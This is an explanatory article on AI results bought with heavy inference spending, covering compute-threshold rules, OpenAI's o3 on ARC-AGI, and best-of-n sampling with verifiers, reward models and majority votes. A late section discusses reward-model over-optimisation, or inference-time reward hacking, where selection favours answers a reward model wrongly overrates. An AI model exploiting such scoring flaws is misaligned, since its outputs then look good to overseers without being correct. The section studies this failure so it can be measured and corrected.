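# AI results bought with heavy inference spending, and whether they count as advancing the frontier

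## Training compute, inference compute and the idea of a frontier

A developer can get better results from an AI system by training a better model or by using more computing power for inference, which means running a trained model. For most of the history of large language models, progress came from training, but since late 2024 some of the most striking results have relied on heavy inference. In the best-known case, OpenAI's model o3 set a record on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, in December 2024 at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. A published result that depends on far more inference than ordinary use allows is a high-inference demonstration.

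Governments and AI companies have tried to restrain AI development mostly through laws and voluntary commitments that apply duties or limits once the computation used to train a model passes a certain size. These rules are a poor fit for results that depend on heavy inference spending, because an existing model can score higher with more inference compute and no new training run.

### From training to use

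A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed arithmetic procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, though the exact size is up to the developer. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so per-token figures from the two companies are not directly comparable.

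The training run is the computation that sets the weights. Its first and traditionally largest stage is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The average score over all the tokens of a test text is the loss, and a lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and a probability of one half would give a loss of 0.69.

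After pretraining, a model continues text well but does little else reliably. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training, the model tries tasks, such as coding problems with tests, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. Raschka says pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

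RL uses a lot of inference, since the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored. That computation still counts as training compute because it goes into updating the model's weights. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference-during-training from inference-at-deployment. High-inference demonstrations rely on inference at deployment, where the money is spent running a model whose weights are already finished.

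### What an answer costs

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week of continuous running. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the size at which the European Union's extra duties begin, would occupy about 53,000 of those chips for a week, or 4,400 for twelve weeks. In practice it would take longer, since no cluster runs at its rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips for such a run would cost about $7 million, and ten times as much for 10^26 FLOP, at an hourly price they admit is optimistic.

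A developer pays for a training run once, but every request uses inference compute. The model generates an answer one token at a time, appending each token to the text and repeating the arithmetic to produce the next. Answering one user doesn't change the weights, so answering the next takes just as much compute.

A hypothetical model that uses a trillion weights for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token and 2 × 10^15 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If the model instead writes a million tokens, either by reasoning at much greater length or by making a thousand separate attempts (samples) from which the developer keeps one, the task takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP. A benchmark of a hundred such puzzles then takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about a week of work for one A100 chip and one fifty-thousandth of a 10^25 FLOP training run. A thousandfold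 increase per task would therefore make most ordinary uses too expensive, but the total would still be negligible on the scale that regulators use for training. This estimate leaves out some overheads, such as the extra work of handling very long texts, but they would have to be enormous to change that conclusion.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Ord compares pretraining to putting an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee more time on the job. The employer pays for the schooling once but pays for the employee's time on every task. As Ord acknowledges, the comparison is slightly too simple, because a more heavily pretrained model usually has more weights and so also costs more per token.

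### Why rules of restraint attach to training

For years capability rose predictably with training compute. Researchers found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, which they call a scaling law, and models with lower loss tended to do better at most other tasks too. Ord said in the 80,000 Hours interview that each halving of the error takes about a million times as much compute. That means error falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so a hundredfold increase, which is about the step between one GPT generation and the next, reduces it by only a fifth. But the relationship held over many orders of magnitude, and that dependability is useful to people drafting rules.

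Heim and Koessler give other reasons why training compute is a convenient trigger. A developer can estimate it before the run begins, and a cloud provider can check it without learning anything about the model's design. It is hard to game, because with a given algorithm a developer who uses less compute gets a worse model. Since it tracks cost, it also spares small firms. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that few companies make the necessary chips, which gives governments a place to intervene. Training runs were also rare when the present rules took shape. As Ansari (2026) puts it in *Beyond Training*, "a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations", and the results defined the frontier. A single compute figure captured most of what mattered because, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of all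 training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act.

Large training runs can also be counted, at least roughly. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models whose training it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it could not rule out. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, a method that came within a factor of 2.2 of the true figure on average when tested on models whose training compute was known. It did not use this method on OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because those models use so much inference compute that a high score no longer indicates how large the training run was. This weaker link between training compute and performance is also a problem for rules based on the size of training runs.

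Defining the frontier by training compute has other problems. Large training runs are becoming more common, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. The largest run also no longer reliably produces the best model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the difference to OpenAI's decision to focus on the later stages of training on a smaller model. In December 2026, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted Anthropic's disclosure that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including RL, and worried about the effect on international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. A commenter replied that "most" allows for the largest Claude models to have used more. That seems right, but the disclosure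 still covers some models that advanced the frontier when they were released.

Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend a compute threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and they never claim that compute measures danger. Their suggestion to count only pretraining compute is now outdated. They made it because later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14%, but Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for RL as for pretraining when it built Grok 4.

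Pretraining still matters. In 2025 Ord reasonably suggested that the era of scaling it up was closing. But in November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's chief scientist published those figures to propose a new kind of restraint. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls for developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them would cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

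Measuring pretraining loss improves on counting FLOP in one respect, since it tracks what a training run achieved and so catches a developer who gets more out of less compute. Kaplan, who welcomes the exchange of data, cautions that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. The loss also stays the same however much someone spends on running the model, so any limit on heavy inference would have to come from the "other measurements".

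### Two meanings of "frontier"

"Advancing the frontier" can mean raising the best score reached at any price, or the best score reached at a stated price per task. The difference would hardly matter for ordinary software, but when an AI system's results improve with more spending, the two scores can move independently.

Suppose in January the best system on some puzzle benchmark scores 55% at $20 per puzzle, while the best $1 system scores 50%. In March a lab takes the $1 system and, without changing its weights, runs it a thousand times on every puzzle and submits the most common answer. It scores 80% at $1,000 per puzzle. A year later another lab releases a small new model that scores 80% for $1 per puzzle.

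| | Best score at any price | Best score at $1 per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| January | 55% | 50% |
| After the March record | 80% | 50% |
| After the cheap model a year later | 80% | 80% |

The March record was a large advance in the best result at any price, but it did not improve the best result available for $1 or less. The cheap model did the opposite. It would probably have earned fewer headlines, though it is the one people would actually use. The $1 limit is arbitrary. With a limit of $1,000, the March record would count as an advance, so anyone who describes a frontier at a given price should name the price and explain why they chose it. One natural choice is the wage of a person who could do the same task.

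"Frontier" commonly means either the best performance overall or the best performance at a given price. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the first, using the best score on a general index of capabilities, which has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, is concerned with the second, and reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than for any other transformative technology in history. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) instead defines a frontier model as one whose training compute ranked in the top ten when it came out. That is a sensible way to organise a database, but under this definition no amount of inference could make a model count as frontier.

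Which meaning of "frontier" matters depends on how often someone needs the answer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord imagines a system that does human-level work. At 10 cents an hour it would upend the labour market, but at $10,000 an hour it might change very little at first. Widespread economic effects therefore depend mostly on price. Price matters much less for a task that someone needs done only once, such as proving a single theorem or finding the information needed to get hold of a biological weapon. This is why Ord thinks inference scaling could increase certain risks of misuse even while it makes advanced models too expensive for most people.

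The lab in the March example set a record by spending a thousand times more on running a model, without training a larger one. If the frontier is the best result achieved at any price, the lab plainly advanced it. But an inspector applying a training-run rule could not count the advance, because the model's weights, training compute and loss were the same the day after the record as the day before.

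A defender of training-run rules can reply that the ability was already in the weights, so the real advance was the earlier training run and the expensive demonstration only revealed it. This reply holds if that run was large enough to come under the rule and somebody then tested the model with a generous inference budget. It does not help if heavy inference can raise a smaller model, which no regulator had reason to examine, to the level the threshold was supposed to catch. Whether it can is an empirical question, and much of the answer depends on how much of a record like o3's came from inference spending and how much from training.

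## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

o3's results are unusually good evidence on that question because the same model took the same test at two very different levels of spending. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested a preview of o3 before its release and published the number of tokens it used along with the scores. These figures isolate the effect of the extra inference fairly well, but they are much less informative about the effect of training.

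### The puzzles and the spending limit

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen before. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid of up to 30 by 30 cells. A model can draw as many samples as its owner will pay for but can submit only two answers.

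The blogger Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, describes a puzzle with coloured rectangles and a few single blue squares. The solver must draw a line between the blue squares and turn every rectangle it crosses blue. Most people see this quickly, but o3 failed the puzzle even with 1,024 samples. ARC-AGI puzzles require only ideas that children usually have before the age of four, such as objects and counting. Two people who took the original private test scored 97% and 98%.

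Developers can download 400 training puzzles, meant to teach a system the format, and another 400 for evaluation. Official scores come from 100 semi-private puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish. To test commercial models, however, ARC Prize has to send these puzzles to companies' servers. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that this carries some risk of leakage, though they were writing about the equivalent set in a later version of the benchmark.

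To appear on the public leaderboard in 2024, a system had to cost less than $10,000 to run, or an average of $100 per puzzle on a 100-puzzle set. The leaderboard therefore tracked the frontier under a spending limit. In June 2024, ARC Prize also launched a competition with a $1 million prize for the first system to reach 85% on a hidden set of puzzles, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024).

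### Six samples and 1,024 samples

OpenAI and ARC Prize announced the o3 results together on 20 December 2024. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize had run the model with 6 samples per puzzle and again with 1,024. The scores and token totals below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The last column is the token total divided by the number of samples.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
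|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 55,800 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 55,700 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,300 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,200 |

The 6-sample run on the semi-private puzzles ranked first on the public leaderboard. The 1,024-sample run cost far too much to qualify, but only that run passed 85%, the target score for ARC Prize's competition. ARC Prize continued the competition because it wanted an efficient, open-source system that could reach that score.

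On the semi-private puzzles, o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, or roughly 42,000 words, so the roughly 170-fold difference in tokens came from making more attempts. OpenAI left open how o3 worked. ARC Prize guessed that the model searched through possible chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) while another model evaluated them, and it attributed the tens of millions of tokens per puzzle to the enormous number of paths such a search must explore. The token counts suggest a simpler explanation, in which the model made 1,024 attempts of the same length as in the smaller setting and some selection procedure picked the answers to submit. Each attempt may have included a search, but the bigger budget did not make it any longer.

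The public-set figures are less consistent, because tokens per sample fall by half in the expensive setting. If that setting used 512 samples per puzzle, its total of 9.5 billion tokens would come to 46,400 per sample, almost the same as in the cheaper setting, so my best guess is that the sample count in that row is wrong.

 ARC Prize has not explained the discrepancy, and the semi-private figures are the safer basis for any calculation.

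The extra samples roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5% on the semi-private puzzles and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public ones. Because the improvement appeared on both sets, it is unlikely to be luck on a small set of puzzles. At the prices ARC Prize now uses, the 6-sample run solved about 76 semi-private puzzles for $2,680, or $35 each. The 1,024-sample run solved about 12 more for an additional $453,000, or roughly $38,000 for each extra puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

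The high-compute setting used 170 times as many tokens as the low-compute one but took only about eleven times as long, 13.8 minutes per puzzle against 1.3. This is possible because separate attempts can run in parallel, so OpenAI relied more on extra chips than on extra time for the improvement.

OpenAI did not publish o3's size, but if o3 was as large as the hypothetical trillion-weight model described earlier, all four runs together took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the EU's training threshold.

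### Three prices for the same tokens

Estimates of what the 1,024-sample setting cost range from about $3,000 to more than $30,000 per puzzle. They all use the same number of tokens but different token prices. Because o3 was not yet on sale, ARC Prize used the price of another OpenAI model, and it has since switched to a different model's price twice.

In December 2024 ARC Prize gave a price only for the 6-sample setting, which Willison recorded as $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles. He multiplied this by 172, ARC Prize's figure for the ratio of compute between the settings, to get about $1.15 million for the 1,024-sample run, or roughly $2,900 per puzzle. The original $6,677 covered 111 million tokens, or $60 per million, the same rate that ARC Prize's figures imply for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. At this rate, the semi-private puzzles cost $20 each with 6 samples and $3,400 each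 with 1,024. ARC Prize listed both figures in a later analysis of the Chinese lab DeepSeek's R1 models.

In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, a much more expensive version of o1. This raised the listed cost of the 6-sample public run tenfold to $66,772, which implies a price of $600 per million tokens. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

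| Price list | Per million tokens | Semi-private puzzle, 6 samples | Semi-private puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize's current results table mixes two of these price lists. Three of its four rows come to exactly $80 per million tokens, but the 6-sample public run is still listed at $66,772, so ARC Prize seems to have missed it in the latest revision. At $80 the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per puzzle instead of $167. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* also mixes prices. It puts the 6-sample setting at around $200 per puzzle, based on o1-pro pricing, and the 1,024-sample setting at $3,400, based on o1 pricing. The 1,024-sample setting used 172 times as much compute, so at the o1-pro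 price it would cost about $34,000 per puzzle.

Whether the leaderboard record was within the rules depends on which price list is used. The 6-sample run on the 100 semi-private puzzles cost about $2,000 at the o1 rate and $2,680 at the o3-pro rate, both well below the $10,000 cap, but about $20,100 at the o1-pro rate. A rule that applied a similar cap to AI developers would have to specify how to price a model that is not yet on sale.

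### How much of the rise came from training

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released earlier in 2024, scored 5% on the original ARC-AGI benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples, a gain of 70.7 points, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, a further 11.8 points. The increase in samples therefore accounts for about a seventh of the total 82.5-point gain.

Only the 11.8-point gain cleanly measures the effect of more inference, because both settings used the same weights. The 70.7-point gain, which is most of the rise, combines the effects of a new model and a larger inference budget. ARC Prize lists o1 at 20.5% with 7,000 tokens per puzzle, 31% with 13,000 and 35% with 22,000. With 6 samples, o3 used 335,000 tokens per puzzle, fifteen times as many as o1 at its highest setting. The comparison includes no run of o3 at o1's budget, or of o1 at o3's, so the two effects cannot be separated.

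ARC Prize was certain that the model mattered: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." It pointed out that four years of ever larger models had raised the score only from 0% to 5%. GPT-4.5, which took more training compute than its successor GPT-5, later scored 0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, as Data Phoenix reported. These results are strong evidence that pretraining alone did little for these puzzles, but weaker evidence about inference, because ARC Prize did not report GPT-4o's score with a thousand attempts at each puzzle. Other methods were also making progress. Programs that tried combinations of operations had reached up to 50% years earlier, and by December 2024 a large ensemble of cheap competition entries scored 81% on the private test.

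The comparison with GPT-4o has another weakness. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. This is legitimate, since the training puzzles exist for this purpose and the test puzzles follow different rules. But a model without this training might have scored lower. ARC Prize said at the time that it had not tested one, and it has not published such a test since. In 2025 ARC Prize described the training data as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". This is probably just imprecise wording, but if it were literally true, it would cast doubt on the public-set scores as well.

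Training on the puzzles matters much more for the 70.7 points than for the 11.8, since o3 had the same training in both settings. The training may still have affected how useful the extra samples were. Extra samples can only help on puzzles that the model sometimes gets right, and o3 still failed about 9% of the public puzzles after 1,024 samples.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one that had set the record. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released version was a different model with less compute available when it answered. Unlike the preview, it could process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, although its other training data probably included some of the public puzzles.

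The released o3 let users choose how much it reasoned. It scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at the low setting and 53% at medium, with seven unanswered puzzles counted as wrong. At the high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for ARC Prize to get a usable result. It got 82% of those right, but that score isn't comparable to the preview's 75.7% because the model finished the easier puzzles first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

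The best score available to a customer was therefore 53%, more than 20 points below the preview's score at its cheaper setting, and customers could not buy the system that set the December record. Nobody can say how much of the drop came from the smaller inference budget, because OpenAI had also changed the training and tuning.

The released o3 was a bigger advance than the preview if the frontier is measured at the price of human labour. Both settings of the preview cost more than the $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize paid people, whichever price list is used. The released o3 cost $2.52 per puzzle at its medium setting on ARC-AGI-2, the only set for which ARC Prize's results give its cost. If it cost about the same on ARC-AGI-1, it raised the best score there for under $5 per puzzle from o1's 35% to 53%. The smaller o4-mini scored about 42% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium, and cost $0.23 per puzzle on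 ARC-AGI-2.

### ARC-AGI at the end of 2026

ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but more complicated rules. The gains from heavy inference did not carry over to it. Data Phoenix gave an estimate of 4% for the o3 preview with 6 samples, and ARC Prize did not expect even the 1,024-sample setting to exceed 20%. The released o3 scored below 3% at both low and medium reasoning effort.

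A result on ARC-AGI-2 later that year was a purer example than o3 of a score bought with inference. Poetiq, an outside developer, wrote software that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly improve its solution to each puzzle, using feedback from the previous round. Chollet and colleagues verified that this raised the score from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at $31. Poetiq gained those 23 points by spending 38 times as much, without training anything. It reported similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle.

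All three versions of the benchmark have since come close to saturation. These are the scores of some leading models, and of one cheaper model, on ARC Prize's *Results* page as of 20 November 2026, with the released o3 for comparison:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
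| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| o3 at medium, April 2025 | 53% | 2.9% | not tested |

Ten of the listed models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the two human testers. In August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small model by 2026 standards, scored 87.5%, the same score that o3 had needed 1,024 samples per puzzle to reach.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the still grids with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the goal and the rules by experiment. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score in September was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, at a cost of $26,098. With that software, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The same model scored 99.9%, at a lower cost of $18,817,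 with other software that kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The change of software raised the score by 37 points, three times what o3 gained from its extra samples.

Spending and scores did not rise together within the standard software either. Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off and 62.7% for $26,098 with reasoning at the maximum, presumably because a model that reasons before it moves needs fewer moves. High spending alone is therefore poor evidence that a score depends on heavy inference.

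Each of these Astra runs cost more than $10,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page still has a note that it shows only systems below that limit, but ARC Prize has said it will report results from both kinds of software there. It no longer seems to enforce the cap that excluded o3's 87.5% score.

ARC Prize published the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with open-source systems that run offline. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner, which cost $0.20 per puzzle. The ARC-AGI-3 results are less settled than the table suggests, because Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% when both run through the standard software. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of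 known ones.

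## Drawing many answers and choosing one

The simplest way to spend more on running a trained model is best-of-n. The developer draws n samples for one task, scores each, and submits the highest-scoring one. The samples differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. o3 probably used best-of-n with its 1,024 samples per ARC-AGI puzzle.

The submitted answer is right only if at least one sample is right and the selector (whatever does the scoring) picks it. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them is right, but does not make a right answer easier to recognise.

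An early large-scale case was AlphaCode, a system for programming contests (DeepMind, 2022). According to *competitive coder*, a summary of the work, AlphaCode wrote a million programs for each problem and kept the thousands that passed the example tests. A second model then made up 50 new test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave identical outputs and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups. This put it at about the level of the median competitor on the contest site Codeforces, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022).

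### How often a right answer turns up

Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sample has a 5% chance of being right, 64 samples give a 96% chance of at least one right answer. If each has a 0.1% chance, 64 samples give only a 6% chance, and reaching 96% takes about 3,300 samples.

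A benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty, so its coverage, the share of tasks that at least one sample solves, is the average of this formula over the tasks. Applying the formula to the average p instead overstates coverage. If half the tasks have p = 5% and half have p = 0.1%, the average p of 2.55% implies 81% coverage at 64 samples, but the real figure is 51% because few of the hard tasks are solved. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a measured example. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would cover 96% of them. The measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

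This mixture also explains why coverage climbs so slowly at large n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over a benchmark, though, the failure rate often follows a much slower power law, because a few problems with a tiny p remain unsolved long after the rest. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works this out for values of p that follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The unsolved share then shrinks roughly as n^−α, where a small α means that many problems have a p close to zero. Halving that share requires multiplying n by 2^(1/α), which is 4 if α is 0.5 and about 1,000 if α is 0.1. o3's errors halved when the number of samples rose 170-fold, which would fit an α of about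 0.13, though two data points are too few to show that its errors follow this curve.

The best-known experiments are in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3 models on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and tried smaller models on two of the sets. Coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, rose with more samples in almost every case. On CodeContests, a collection of contest programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The exception was Pythia, a family of older models with less training on code, which solved none of the CodeContests problems even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

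Drawing more answers doesn't help when the model has no chance of solving the problem. Mixing in a different model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH problems. Combining them would have added 5 points if their failures had been independent, but it added 1.6.

A very small chance p that a single sample is correct is nearly as bad as no chance. *A short comment on AlphaCode* notes that AlphaCode needed a million samples to reach a 34% success rate on 20-line programs. If the number of samples grows exponentially with a program's length, a 200-line program might need 10^60. Models now routinely write programs longer than that because later training raised p.

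### Exact checks and leaky ones

Selection is easiest when software can check the answer. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. A developer can stop at the first accepted proof, which takes 1/p attempts on average if each attempt succeeds with probability p. The system's score is therefore its coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

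Even so, the gains shrink as the number of samples grows. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that the 671-billion-parameter version of its model proved 82.4% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, with 32 samples per problem, and 88.9% with 8,192, or 256 times as many. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that its prover solved 48 problems with 32 samples, 59 with 64 and 93 with 2,048 on PutnamBench, a harder set drawn from a university mathematics competition.

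The leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) shows how much the model matters. InternLM 7B solved 4 of the 672 PutnamBench problems with 4,096 attempts at each, while GPT-5 solved 28 with one attempt and ten tool calls. The proof checker could not help InternLM on the other 668 problems because none of the model's attempts were correct.

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results, are less reliable. Brown and colleagues applied repeated sampling to SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% when one success in 250 attempts was enough, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. But the benchmark's own grading tests picked out the successful attempts. An engineer with a new bug doesn't have those tests, so I would read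 the 56% as coverage, not as a score that a working system could submit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) similarly argues that human-written tests are rarely available in practice and that any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits what resampling can achieve.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for that ceiling. Say the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, and the developer submits one of the accepted answers at random. As n grows, the chance that the submitted answer is right approaches

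p / (p + f(1 − p))

If each sample has a chance p of being right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, then p and f determine how often an accepted answer is right. When both are 5%, 64 samples have a 96% chance of including a right answer, but an accepted answer has only a 51% chance of being right. When p is 0.1% and f is still 5%, that chance falls to 2%, however many samples the developer draws. An accepted answer is more likely to be right than wrong only if f is smaller than about p. The verifier must therefore be more exact when right answers are rarer, and heavy sampling is mostly of interest when they are rare.

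Tests also accept a larger share of wrong programs as models improve, because a stronger model's wrong programs look more like correct ones. Iyengar compared the original tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with much more thorough ones. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

Rejecting right answers also lowers accuracy, mainly when few answers are drawn. Iyengar reports that a software agent fixed 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, another set of real bug reports, in a single try. Filtering that try through a model-based verifier lowered the rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt.

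### Reward models and over-optimisation

Most tasks have no test suite or proof checker. A common substitute is a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that best-of-n with a reward model works with almost any answering model and requires no further training of that model.

Choosing the highest score also selects for the reward model's mistakes, because each score is the true quality plus an error. With four samples, the top score probably belongs to a good answer. With 500, it may well belong to an odd answer that the reward model badly overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse, after the auction bidder who wins by overestimating the prize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found the effect in both best-of-n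 and RL against a reward model, and fitted formulas that predict its size. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), true quality at first rises roughly with the square root of how far the selected answers have drifted from the model's usual ones, then falls past some point.

Accuracy can fall steeply when a reward model chooses from too many samples. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block drew up to 512 samples per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a reward model to choose one. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, peaked at 79.3% and then dropped to 71.5% at 512 samples. On the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows the reward model's scores still climbing on GSM8K while accuracy falls, so a developer has to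 check some answers for correctness to know when to stop.

To try to fix this, Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. A large prediction error marks an answer as unusual, so they subtracted the error from the answer's score. Accuracy on GSM8K then held at 81.1% at 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy with the combined score still fell to 11.0%. Selecting on typicality alone ended at 22.1%, so including the reward model lowered accuracy on that benchmark.

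Sriraman and Block (2026) partly defend the method in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They prove that, under mild conditions, properly tuned best-of-n is optimal when answers are judged by how often they win head-to-head comparisons. That measure is sensible for a chatbot but matters much less for a mathematics problem with one right answer.

### Majority votes

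Another option is to submit the answer that comes up most often, which needs no scoring model. This works even when most samples are wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. In 1,000 samples, the right answer appears about 300 times and the most common wrong answer about 100 times at most, so this method picks the right answer almost every time, even though a single sample would be wrong 70% of the time.

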